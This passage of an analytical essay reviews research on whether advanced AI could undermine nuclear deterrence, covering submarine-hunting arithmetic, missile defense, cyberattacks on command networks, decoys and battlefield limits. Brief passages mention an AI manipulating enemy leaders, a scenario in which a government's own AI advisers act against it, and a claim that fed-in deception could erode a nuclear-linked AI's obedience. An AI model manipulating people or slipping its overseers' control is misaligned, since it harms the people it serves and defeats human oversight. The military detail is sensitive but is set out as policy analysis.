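Redundancy almost solves the problem if the backups are independent. It helps much less when one flaw can disable both copies, as when the same decoy can fool two sensors of the same design. Correlation between different steps raises the chance of a perfect attack, because fewer things can go wrong separately. But if all the steps succeed or fail together, then one time in a thousand they all fail and the attacker faces the rival's entire arsenal.

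So multiplying probabilities can't by itself rule out a first strike. With Aschenbrenner's millions or billions of tiny drones, an attacker could send a thousand after each launcher, and it would hardly matter if most failed. But drones of the same design wouldn't fail independently, since a jammer that stops one will probably stop many others.

The attacker wouldn't know which of these assumptions was true, which is its greater difficulty. It can test a drone thousands of times, but it can't rehearse the attack on the real enemy, whose reactions are among the things most likely to go wrong. Fearon allows that AI might improve simulations of the attack, but he doubts that anyone could tell whether the new ones were better or just misleading, since there would be no real cases to check them against.

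How sure would a leader need to be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to AGI mathematically, includes a formula for the Cold War case:

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is a loss that the attacker suffers either way. V* is how much victory must be worth before attacking is better than waiting. If I is negligible, then at a 37 percent chance of success, victory must be worth 1.7 times the damage from a failed attack. At 98 percent, it need only be worth about a fiftieth of that damage. If failure would be a national catastrophe, even a fiftieth of the damage is a great deal to risk for a gain that the country could live without. But the formula assumes that a country that waits will survive. A leader who expects to be attacked or subjugated soon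 has less to lose by striking, and might accept much worse odds.

Fearon thinks a calculated surprise attack is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches much gloomier conclusions about AGI because it relies on an assumption Fearon disputes, that the leader in AGI will dominate in every domain and so have no retaliation to fear.

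### What computers might never work out

Fearon's argument about complexity draws heavily on the work of Edward Geist of RAND. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist argues that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if it leaves retaliatory forces safe. Lin (2025) reviews the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer* and explains why Geist doubts that better analysis will ever reveal everything on a battlefield. One reason is that the data may be faulty or planted by the enemy. Analysts need a theory of which reports to ignore, and more reports of the same doubtful quality won't give them one. Karadeniz (2025), in another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, says Geist also stresses that forces can hide by moving and by exploiting ambiguous signals and complicated surroundings.

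Geist's more technical reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings. Extra sensors rule some of them out but also make the calculation bigger, and according to Lin, Geist argues that the work grows faster than anyone can add computers. For example, if two sensors each detect 20 objects, there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to match one set of detections with the other. A standard method still finds the best match quickly, but with three sensors, no known method is both exact and fast in every case.

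Fearon reports that Geist thinks the calculations for a disarming strike may be intractable even for quantum computers. Fearon also cites *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), in which Geist and Alvin Moon discuss limits on AGI from complexity theory and physics.

Lin, who admires the book, makes clear that this argument has a gap. "Intractable" describes the worst cases, and the cases that arise in a real war may be easier. An approximate answer may also be good enough, since an attacker doesn't need to know exactly where a submarine is if it can narrow the search to an area small enough to bombard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which lists fundamental limits on superintelligence, also notes that limits from complexity are often worst-case bounds and that approximations often do well with far less computing.

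Geist therefore hasn't proved that AI could not find a rival's nuclear forces. But approximate methods depend on simplifying assumptions, and in war an opponent tries to make those assumptions false. A defender can deliberately create hard cases with decoys and false signals. It also knows its own forces best, so it can simulate attacks on them and test its countermeasures, while the attacker has to guess what those are. Lin gives historical examples, including air forces' use of jamming, low flying and chaff (metal strips that clutter a radar screen) after radar exposed their bombers. Geist expects AI to help most with this kind of defense. Fearon can accept the gap in the mathematics because he needs to show only that an attacker could not be confident of success.

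### Attacks on the command network

Hacking is the quickest of Aschenbrenner's routes to a decisive advantage. Fearon considers two ways an AI could attack: disabling the communications leaders use to order a nuclear launch, or sabotaging the weapons themselves, as the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. He thinks the effects of either would probably be temporary, though he admits that a country might need a long time to replace ruined weapons. An attacker who had cut the communications would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government to remove the threat for good.

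Fearon proposes air-gapping the systems much more rigorously, which means keeping them physically separate from outside networks. Submarines and some mobile launchers must receive signals through water or air, so for those links he suggests strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. He is less sure here than elsewhere. He "would be surprised" if there were no clever way to make the links impenetrable, and says in a footnote that he doesn't know how much the problem matters. An enemy could still jam the signals even if encryption kept it from forging orders.

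Even a temporary network failure might be long enough for a first strike to succeed. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), calculates that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the attack and order a reply. A half-hour network failure could therefore let an attacker destroy a country's missile silos, and any launchers and bombers still at their bases. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warn that physical attacks by autonomous weapons could also knock out both command centers and the nuclear weapons themselves.

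Submarines at sea, however, would survive having their communications cut. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack wipes out the government. An attacker would have to find those submarines before their captains gave up waiting for orders, so hacking alone probably wouldn't be enough against a country with several at sea.

Fearon suggests that if both sides could penetrate each other's systems, this might even slightly favor peace, since neither could trust its own forces to carry out a complicated attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that secret intrusions could have the opposite effect, because a government that doesn't know a rival has compromised its systems may enter a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided. Which effect is stronger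 depends on whether leaders suspect the intrusion, and they often wouldn't.

### Shields and ways around them

Fearon considers perfect missile defense even harder to achieve than a disarming first strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and so can weapons that travel part of the way around the world in orbit. Decoys cost less than the interceptors fired at them. A country that feared AI might take over communications with its missiles could program the missiles before launch and send no further signals, though he acknowledges this would be dangerous.

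Aschenbrenner's answer is to have thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. pimpale gives the present American total as 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting. Against 100 missiles, ten interceptors this accurate per missile would have about a 97 percent chance of stopping all 100 if their misses were independent, so thousands per missile would be far more than enough. But a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next. If there is a 5 percent chance that the enemy has found a trick that works against the whole design, the shield has at least a 5 percent chance of failing, however many interceptors it has.

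Aschenbrenner cites the interception of Iran's missiles, but that example is less encouraging in a nuclear war, where stopping 99 percent of 300 missiles would still let three through.

pimpale offers a more careful version of the case against Fearon, by combining an imperfect first strike with an imperfect defense. The attacker strikes in peacetime, when the silos, bombers and mobile launchers are all at known locations and only a few submarines are hidden. Thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space then deal with whatever survives. This weakens the argument that thousands of steps must all go right, because the attacker can afford some failures. It can't afford many, though, since a single missed submarine may carry a dozen or more missiles with several warheads each.

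The same post estimates that this would take two to five years once one country has a large enough AI lead. The lead of about two years that Aschenbrenner wants might be just long enough, but the two or three months in *AI 2027* would be too short unless the lead grew quickly. The rival would also have some warning, because 100,000 interceptors in orbit would be hard to hide. pimpale replies that the side with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than the other side could invent a new one. That may be true of design, but both sides would still have to build what they designed.

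Fearon's final argument is that nuclear bombs don't have to arrive by missile. A country could hide them in its enemy's territory, on the seabed or in remote orbits, or release them near ports in small uncrewed submarines. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defense. Ukraine has smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

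Smuggled bombs would be a risky deterrent. Drug traffickers can lose many shipments and stay in business, but the discovery of one nuclear bomb in an American city could start the war that the bomb was supposed to prevent. The enemy must also believe that the bombs exist without learning where they are. Still, the general idea has some support from experts at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) say that the United States has developed but never deployed a broad range of weapons that don't share the weaknesses of its present forces. They think that with constant innovation, it could probably always threaten unacceptable retaliation. Aschenbrenner himself imagines new nuclear weapons that could be delivered undetected, which would help a country to retaliate as well as to attack.

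No one, including Fearon, can refute Aschenbrenner's suggestion that nuclear weapons might be switched off remotely. A government can't sensibly plan around a weapon with no known mechanism, but not knowing of one is weak evidence that none exists. The disagreement is about how much weight to give unforeseen discoveries, and a billion superintelligent scientists would presumably make some.

### Fearon's concessions

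Fearon makes one clear exception, for mind control. Deterrence could fail without a shot being fired if only one side had AI that could reliably manipulate the other's leaders or the people who operate its weapons. He finds this fanciful, but the race ending of *AI 2027* comes fairly close to it, since neither country's arsenal is any use against its government's own AI advisers. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own, so his chapter is a much better answer to Aschenbrenner's disarming strike than to the catastrophe in *AI 2027*.

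Fearon also concedes that deterrence might survive in a more dangerous form. If AI weakened a country's ability to retaliate, the country would build more weapons and change how it controlled them, and some of these changes could make an accidental war more likely. Generous and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their own proposal could set off a destabilizing arms race. Horowitz (2026) thinks that nuclear-armed states are less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation when they are confident they can retaliate. Fear of losing that ability could therefore do harm even if it were mistaken, as Rendall and colleagues argue in reply to Fearon. Karl Mueller makes a similar point elsewhere in the same volume.

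Fearon is right that the arrival date matters little to his main argument, because a disarming strike would be as hard to rehearse in 2027 as in 2047. But his confidence in countermeasures depends on timing, since a defender must have them ready before the attacker's new weapons. He says only that the speed of countermeasures would depend on political and organizational circumstances. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. Programs like these would come too late against an attacker who needed only two to five years. A country that noticed the threat late would have to rely on quicker measures, such as keeping bombers in the air or giving submarine captains more freedom to fire, which are among the most likely to start a war by mistake.

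## How quickly hidden nuclear forces could be found and hidden again

A country that learns late that its missile submarines are vulnerable can't replace them in time, but it can find better ways to hide them and its mobile launchers. Some methods take only days or months. Three publications from 2025 on this contest between hiding and finding all express doubt that AI would easily end nuclear deterrence, and concern about what governments would do to preserve it.

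Of these, only *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) names Aschenbrenner. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, write that his claim about sensors and tiny drones could be right but that they "remain unsure". Lawfare published their article on March 26, 2025, eight days before *AI 2027* came out.

The other two responses address only the claim that the forecasts share. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, wrote *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* for Foreign Affairs in August 2025. In it, they quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang on the total dominance that advanced AI might bring. They went into more detail in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026). Iskander Rehman, a defense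 analyst formerly at RAND, wrote the third response, *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw?*, which the Modern War Institute at West Point published on November 11, 2025.

None of the three relies on AGI arriving late. Goldstein and Salib think the question could matter greatly within two to five years. These writers differ from Aschenbrenner mostly in considering the time for countermeasures, which he leaves out.

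### The arithmetic of a submarine hunt

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy describes how AI might find hidden submarines. It would combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic detectors that pick up a steel hull, satellite radar that might detect a wake on the surface, intercepted messages, and spies. Underwater drones would patrol the gaps. For a disarming strike, the system would have to track every submarine at once.

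Winter-Levy relies here on a paper by Tom Stefanick of the Brookings Institution, which puts numbers on the problem. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, imagines ten American attack submarines looking for five Chinese or Russian missile submarines in 3 million square kilometers of sea. The assumptions favor the hunters. Each one hears everything within 10 kilometers and never has a false alarm, nobody interferes, and the hunters know which fifth of the area each target is in. If the targets kept still, the search would take 63 days. But they move, and can slip into water that the hunters have already covered, so the chance of finding a given submarine within *t* days is roughly

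$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/63}$$

After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is about 10 percent. After about 180 days, the chance of having found any particular one reaches 95 percent, but the chance of having found all five is still only 77 percent.

The same formula shows how much AI would have to improve the search. Doubling the number of searchers, their speed or the distance at which they can hear would halve the 63 days. For a 99 percent chance of finding all five submarines within a day, the search would have to be nearly 400 times faster. About 4,000 drones could do that if each heard as well as an attack submarine, which is close to the "few thousand" in *AI 2027*. But small drones would hear much less well, because sensitive sonar needs a long array of sensors. If each drone had a range of 1 kilometer, the attacker would need about 40,000.

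Following a submarine is harder than finding it. When a drone runs low on power, another has to take over wherever the submarine has gone by then. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal each other over 10 kilometers, which is probably too far to do secretly, and calculates that the attacker would need about 100,000 drones to cover 10 million square kilometers of ocean. At the same spacing, the 3 million square kilometers near China would require 30,000. Longer-lasting batteries would barely reduce these numbers, because the number of drones needed depends on how far apart they can be and still communicate.

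False alarms also make it harder to find submarines. Search software may have to decide millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine or noise. If it mistakes noise for a submarine once in 100,000 decisions, every million decisions produce ten false alarms. Making it less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more real submarines. Stefanick reports that when false alarms become too dense, tracking software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. This is a firmer limit than Geist's argument about complexity, because better calculation can't make up for bad data. A superintelligence might still overcome it by inventing better sensors.

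Satellites are the most obvious way to search for submarines. Govind Pimpale, who wrote the counterforce blog post under the name pimpale, proposes large constellations of them in a later, shorter piece, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Radar satellites would search for wakes, and laser satellites would search underwater. The lasers need clear weather, and CSIS's *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection* puts their current limit at a depth of 200 meters, which some expect to reach 500. Stefanick finds no evidence that radar can reliably track missile submarines that stay deep and move slowly.

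Other specialists disagree about how serious the threat to hidden forces is. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds that AI applied to passive sonar is the only technology in this debate that improves detection, and that the improvement is not revolutionary. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, think new technologies could together make it possible to track submarines, launchers and bombers persistently, which would weaken deterrence.

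Rapid AI progress could also undermine the reassuring forecasts. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, but he considers only the kind of AI that existed in early 2025. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence would fit ten years of military technology into one, a 20-year forecast could be out of date in two years. Stefanick's assumptions about sensors might then be wrong, though his search geometry would still hold.

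### Trucks, nets and false submarines

Missile trucks may be easier than submarines to find with AI, because much of the data needed already exists. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training software to recognize them. As early as 2020, FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* argued that advanced technology was giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces.

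An attacker could bombard the whole area that a launcher might have reached since it was last sighted. On open ground, a truck moving at speed *v* for a time *t* could be anywhere in an area of π(*vt*)². At 60 kilometers an hour, with 30 minutes between sighting and impact, that is about 2,800 square kilometers. If AI and missiles based closer to the target cut the delay to ten minutes, the area falls to about 310 square kilometers. Doubling the truck's speed would quadruple the area. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which helps the attacker, and being able to redirect missiles in flight would help even more.

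The defender's countermeasures are often crude. Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest nets over roads, decoy trucks, fewer radio transmissions, and moving at night or under cloud. In a war, the defender could also shoot down satellites. Most of these measures don't require advanced AI, so a country could use them even if it were far behind in the AI race. The quickest is to move mobile launchers out of their garrisons, which works only if the warning comes before the missiles arrive. According to pimpale, both Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime.

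AI could also make deception much better. Rehman imagines a "fog-of-war machine" that puts fake objects into satellite pictures, feeds false data to detection software and impersonates officers in the nuclear chain of command. At sea, drones could adjust their signatures to imitate a missile submarine. If five submarines sailed with 45 convincing decoys, an attacker would have to follow all 50.

Decoys that fool the enemy's best AI are hard to build, because a country that is behind in AI may not know how that AI identifies its targets. Sound is fairly easy to fake. Stefanick says a recording of a submarine and an underwater loudspeaker are enough. But a small drone can't push aside as much water as a missile submarine, which is about 170 meters long and 13 meters wide. If the attacker could recognize wakes by satellite, drones that only sounded like submarines wouldn't work. Decoys therefore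 work best when the defender uses several kinds and the attacker can't check one type of evidence against another.

China and Russia also have the advantage of keeping their missile submarines close to home, where sensors on the seabed can listen for intruders. The longer an intruder searches, the more likely the sensors are to hear it. If the sensors find intruders four times as fast as an intruder finds submarines, the defender has an 80 percent chance of making the first discovery. A missile submarine can also pass over its own side's sensors to expose anything following it. Stefanick thinks AI would help the defender more in these waters, because the defender can collect years of data on the background noise.

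### Two things that nobody would know

Rehman argues that a decisive lead in finding nuclear forces may be "fleeting and hard to assess in real time." He expects AI to favor sometimes the finder and sometimes the hider, as new techniques spread quickly and each side adapts. The difficulty of assessing a lead is a stronger reason for restraint than its short duration. A disarming strike takes hours, so a government that was ready could use an advantage that lasted only a month. The uncertainty that Fearon describes would hold it back. Lalwani adds that the government could not be sure where all the weapons were unless it was sure that no countermeasure had worked.

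Rehman also claims that neither side may know when superintelligence has arrived. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Even with that evidence, some senior American officials refused to believe the test had happened. Superintelligence would probably leave no such trace, and even its makers might take a while to recognize what they had. Rehman cites the shock over the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap, capable models as a sign of how badly countries can misjudge their rivals.

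This complicates Aschenbrenner's fear of an early attack on data centers, because the country that is behind would have to know when to attack. It might miss the moment or mistake an ordinary model for the dangerous one. But the same ignorance delays countermeasures, since a government has little reason to hurry if it thinks it still has years. Espionage could solve part of the problem. In *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model, which gives it a working copy of its rival's AI and therefore much better evidence than dust collected in a filter.

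A government can also start hiding its nuclear forces before superintelligence arrives, so the exact timing matters most to one that chooses to wait. Data centers are large and visible, and forecasts of superintelligence are public, so governments have some warning. Nets and decoys are also already useful against ordinary satellites.

### Goldstein and Salib's two possibilities

Goldstein and Salib argue that whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than who builds AGI first. They use OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition adds autonomy to the usual meaning of the term.

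If deterrence survives, they say, the winner of the race will not "rule the world". Like Fearon, they expect it to have the upper hand only in disputes that don't threaten a nuclear rival's survival. If America lost the race, it could no longer police the globe, and its threats of nuclear war over the South China Sea would not be believable, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory. If AGI breaks deterrence, the world is in grave danger whoever wins. Countries would take desperate risks to keep their ability to retaliate, and if they failed, the winner could demand tribute or annex whatever it wanted.

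The second half of this argument doesn't show that it is unimportant which country wins, because Aschenbrenner most wants the winner to be a democracy if it can annex other countries at will. Goldstein and Salib do show that he can't assume the winner will have that power without also accepting the desperate risks that come before it.

Their two possibilities also leave out a middle one, in which AI destroys most but not all of a rival's arsenal. Winter-Levy says nuclear specialists disagree about what that would be worth. Most academics think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would be so terrible that destroying the rest would bring no useful advantage. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A president who held that view might threaten a rival more boldly after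 a partial success. So AI might change how countries behave in a crisis even if it never makes a disarming strike safe.

Like Fearon, all these writers accept that deterrence could survive but become more dangerous. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect a frightened government to let the crews of mobile launchers fire on their own authority, so that the crews need fewer radio orders. Launchers that drive faster also have more accidents. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry especially about India and Pakistan, which have less money and less experience of managing nuclear forces. Goldstein and Salib mention "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically unless someone keeps sending a signal not to. They also think the country with AGI might start many more proxy wars even if deterrence holds, because it would expect to win them.

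Rehman adds that if governments connect advanced AI to their nuclear forces, and their enemies constantly feed it false data, the deception might damage whatever keeps the AI obedient. This is speculative, and he gives no example of it happening. If he is right, the deception that protects submarines could also make the AI that guards them less safe. He suggests that nuclear powers might agree not to interfere with each other's systems.

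### Takeoff in months, submarines in years

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage with how fast the threatened country adapts. If the first is faster, there is a "window of vulnerability". He also draws a distinction, which the forecasts overlook, between advances a rival may not notice, such as better software for reading data its enemy already collects, and those it will notice, such as thousands of sensors being placed in the ocean.

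| What the leader gains | When it could use it | Would the rival notice? | Quickest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software to find launchers in existing data | Soon after the software works | Probably not | Dispersal, nets, decoys, radio silence |
| A large constellation of radar satellites | After years of launches at today's pace | Yes | Jamming, decoys, anti-satellite weapons |
| Thousands of undersea drones | One to two years after superintelligence, at the pace of *AI 2027* | Probably, once there are many | Home-water sensors, mines, decoys |

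In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a rival that began to respond when AI took over AI research would have about 16 to 33 months, including takeoff, before the undersea drones were ready. That is far too short to develop a new class of submarine, but probably long enough to install seabed sensors in home waters, lay minefields and build many decoys. Graham and Singer's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a five-layer network, from the seabed to space, that the Chinese military is already building across the western Pacific. It threatens American submarines as well as protecting Chinese ones, and its scale supports Winter-Levy's point that nobody can build such a network unseen.

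Pimpale objects that the leader could build faster and more cheaply than the rival could respond. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, so each new silo or launcher would cost the defender more than it would cost the attacker to defeat it. His own figures make a tenfold cut look optimistic. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts. He also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. A rival two or three months behind, as in *AI 2027*, would get the same savings two or three months later, so the objection is much stronger if the lead is several years.

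The Cold War offers mixed evidence on how quickly countries adapt. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often follow Soviet submarines because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. One American admiral later recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." The Soviet Union therefore stayed partly exposed for about two decades, despite strong reasons to fix the problem. Yet the United States never tried a disarming strike, and Winter-Levy doubts that it ever had the means for one. Slow adaptation did not lead to disaster, but the Soviet Union also had missiles on land that the Navy could not follow.

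Having several kinds of force matters just as much against AI. Better software might expose China's mobile launchers within months of takeoff, but China's submarines would stay hidden until someone built the sensors to find them. The danger is greater for a country that depends mostly on mobile missiles, as North Korea does. Rehman asks what would happen if South Korea, which already plans to strike the North's missiles, could track them this way. The United States has no mobile launchers and keeps a larger share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China, so it would be hurt most if submarines became easy to find. But its submarines patrol an area about ten times as large as China's, which would take about ten times as long to search. For some years at least, an American lead in AI would probably threaten China's forces more than a Chinese lead would threaten America's.

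Countermeasures can therefore keep pace with weapons that the leader has to build, if the defender starts work when the leader starts building, but they may not keep pace with software that improves in secret. To guard against such software, China would have to hide its launchers as if the breakthrough had already happened, keeping more of them on the roads in peacetime and trusting more crews to act without orders.

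## Alex Weisiger's case that battlefield gains would be limited

A country with well-hidden nuclear forces can still lose a conventional war, for example over Taiwan. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AGI would help in such a war, but that the gains are easy to overstate and getting AGI first would matter less than people expect. He makes this case in an essay that Perry World House published on November 24, 2025.

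Weisiger addresses the general claim without naming Aschenbrenner or *AI 2027*. So does *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, Henry and Shattuck's conference report, which accompanied his essay. Weisiger says he isn't equipped to judge how soon AGI might arrive, so he supposes that it has arrived and asks what it could do. His timing objections concern what happens afterward, when rivals adapt and factories have to replace losses. He gives no figures for either.

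Weisiger thinks AGI could outperform people by making better or faster decisions. This division leaves out what matters most to Aschenbrenner, a huge AI workforce that invents weapons. Weisiger does discuss "wonder-weapons" under the heading of speed, but he mostly treats AGI as a very good military commander.

### Why a perfect general would still lose battles

Weisiger argues that in war each side quickly learns to be unpredictable. Game theorists call this playing a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random among several moves, with fixed odds for each, as Fearon's general does with a coin. Suppose an army can attack along either of two roads, and the defender can block only one. If the attack always fails on the blocked road and always succeeds on the open one, a defender who chooses which road to block by tossing a fair coin will hold out half the time, even against a superintelligent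 attacker.

That result depends on the roadblock working, though. If the attacker's weapons can break through a blocked road 80 percent of the time, the same coin toss gives the attacker a 90 percent chance of success. Randomizing protects a defender from an enemy who thinks better, but not from one with much better weapons. Even against an enemy who thinks better, the protection is imperfect in practice because people are bad at choosing at random. Computer programs have beaten top professionals at poker since 2017, even though both sides mix their strategies.

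A side can also lose some battles and still win nearly every war. If it has a 60 percent chance of winning each of 25 independent battles, it has about an 85 percent chance of winning most of them. With 101 battles, the chance is about 98 percent. But real battles affect one another, and sometimes one decision settles a whole campaign.

Weisiger's example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come, and they sent their forces into the Low Countries while the Germans came through the Ardennes. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. Weisiger writes that an AGI might have found the best gamble available, but it would still have been a gamble. This is right but incomplete, because an AI with better intelligence about French reserves would have known more about the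 odds. The example is also slightly awkward for Weisiger, because it shows that a great power can collapse within weeks even when its enemy has no large lead in technology.

He adds that a military AGI would probably have blind spots, especially when new, and that enemies would look for them. Today's models still have such blind spots. A superintelligence might have fewer, but nobody would know about a blind spot until an enemy found it.

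Even an AI that made no mistakes would have to get through a prepared defense. Modern firepower destroys forces that bunch together, so defenders spread out, hide, combine different kinds of weapons and give up ground to gain time. An AGI might simulate all of this and find the way through with the smallest losses, but Weisiger thinks even that "would still be far from free." He expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defenses even stronger. If so, a lead in AI is worth more to the side that wants to keep what it has. In a war over Taiwan, that side would be the United States and its partners, so a Chinese lead would be worth less than an American lead of the same length.

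Weisiger thinks the lessons of past wars will still apply. CSIS's *How to Think About Modern Warfare* (2025) casts some doubt on this, arguing that war is now changing too quickly to fit a model of steady evolution. That objection bears on the claim that prepared defenses have an advantage, which depends on history, but not on the point about unpredictability.

### Hacking an army

Weisiger thinks cyberwar is where AGI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin, but he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenseless. No cyberattack has disabled a whole society, even though Russia has had every reason to use its full capability against Ukraine. Critical systems are also often air-gapped, and he says AGI would have no reliable way around that.

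That record comes from human hackers, though, so it is weak evidence of what much better hackers could do. Air gaps can also fail, because a technician may connect a system by mistake. The Stuxnet worm reached Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection, apparently because someone carried it in on a USB drive. Weisiger's word "reliable" matters because an attacker might well cross some air gaps but couldn't count on crossing all of them on the day of an attack.

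Air gaps also suit conventional forces less well than nuclear ones. A missile silo can operate without most outside connections, but aircraft, ships and drones need radio links, and armies get many of their supplies through civilian ports, railways and contractors. Henry and Shattuck warn that as armed forces come to depend on AI services, one bad model or compromised link could disrupt an entire chain of command. They recommend offline backups that people can operate by hand.

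Hacking may do the most damage when it helps ordinary weapons hit their targets. According to The Economist's *WARS ARE HARD TO WIN* (2026), Israel hacked traffic cameras in Tehran to track Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as it closed in to kill him. Because this kind of attack needs no new weapons factory, a country that reached superintelligence first and already had a strong air force could in principle combine the two within months. This is the most credible version of Aschenbrenner's claim about "mere months".

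The effect might not last. Once an attack begins, the defender can disconnect its systems, restore backups and fix the flaws, so the attacker would need forces ready to exploit the confusion immediately. But a fix only helps once defenders apply it, which can take a long time even when the fix is only software. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, argues in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that slow adaptation has left the American security establishment unprepared.

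### Nets, jammers and replacement drones

Weisiger next considers whether AGI could win by acting too fast for people to respond, perhaps with drone swarms or with sensors that make everything on the battlefield visible. He answers that in the war in Ukraine, each innovation has led to countermeasures that limit it. As drones became more important, both sides invested in jammers and simple nets. The Economist likewise finds that technology has made battlefields in Ukraine and Iran more transparent, but that the transparency is "always partial, always sporadic".

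A weapon that works well becomes the enemy's main target. Weisiger thinks no system would survive for long in a war between equals, so a force that used AGI would have to keep replacing its equipment. A force that starts with 10,000 drones, loses 10,000 a month and receives 5,000 a month would run out after two months, however capable the drones are. To keep fighting, it would have to lose fewer drones or make more.

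He also argues that many of the benefits of speed will be available well before AGI. A rival without AGI could still have fast automated defenses, which would reduce the value of being first. Small Wars Journal presents a much harsher view, that when two AGI-enabled forces fight, the side that pauses for human intervention will see its forces shattered. That prediction concerns a war in which both sides have AGI, so it is an argument about how to command such forces and not about the value of a lead. (Whether people could safely leave the decisions to machines is the subject of Jon Lindsay's critique.)

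The two armies in Ukraine also have fairly similar technology, which helps each understand and copy what the other does. In 1991, Iraq found no way to counter American guided weapons during more than five weeks of bombing and a short ground war. Weisiger accepts that the gap between advanced and unprepared forces would grow, but his argument is about two capable powers. Whether China would still be a capable power relative to a United States with superintelligent AI depends on how fast American weapons improve.

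### When a lead opens a window

Weisiger's points about adaptation and supply become clearer with some numbers, which are not his. Let *L* be the lead in months. Let *P* be the time that the leader needs to produce and field a weapon, and *R* the time that the rival needs, each counted from when that country's AI is good enough to design it. Let *C* be the time from the weapon's first use until the rival has a countermeasure. If the leader uses the weapon as soon as it can, its advantage begins in month *P* and lasts for

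$$W = \min(L + R - P,\; C)$$

If the result is zero or less, the window never opens.

| Assumptions, with a six-month lead | Window opens | Window closes | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides need 24 months | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Both need 60 months | Month 60 | Month 66 | 6 months |
| Both need 24 months; countermeasure 3 months after first use | Month 24 | Month 27 | 3 months |
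| Leader needs 36 months, rival 24 | Never | – | None |
| Leader needs 12 months, rival 24 | Month 12 | Month 30 | 18 months |

The first two rows show that equally slow production on both sides delays the advantage without shortening it. A good countermeasure shortens it, as does a slower organization in the leading country than in its rival. In the fourth row, the rival has the weapon in month 30, six months before the country that could have designed it first.

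That case may be realistic for the United States. Henry and Shattuck report that conference participants thought America led in the most advanced models, while China was ahead in robotics and in putting AI to use. They expected the country that best spreads AI through its economy and government to win. They also thought AGI would probably emerge gradually, but the report offers little evidence for this assumption about takeoff time. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, a companion to Weisiger's essay, Dumbacher (2025) similarly expects AGI to follow the path of earlier innovations that are not themselves weapons.

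The last row shows the case Aschenbrenner's argument depends on. If superintelligence cuts the leader's production and fielding time from 24 months to 12 while the rival's stays at 24, a six-month lead becomes an 18-month window. But a rival only six months behind in AI would soon be able to speed up its own factories. If it also needed 12 months, the window would run from month 12 to month 18, the same length as the original lead.

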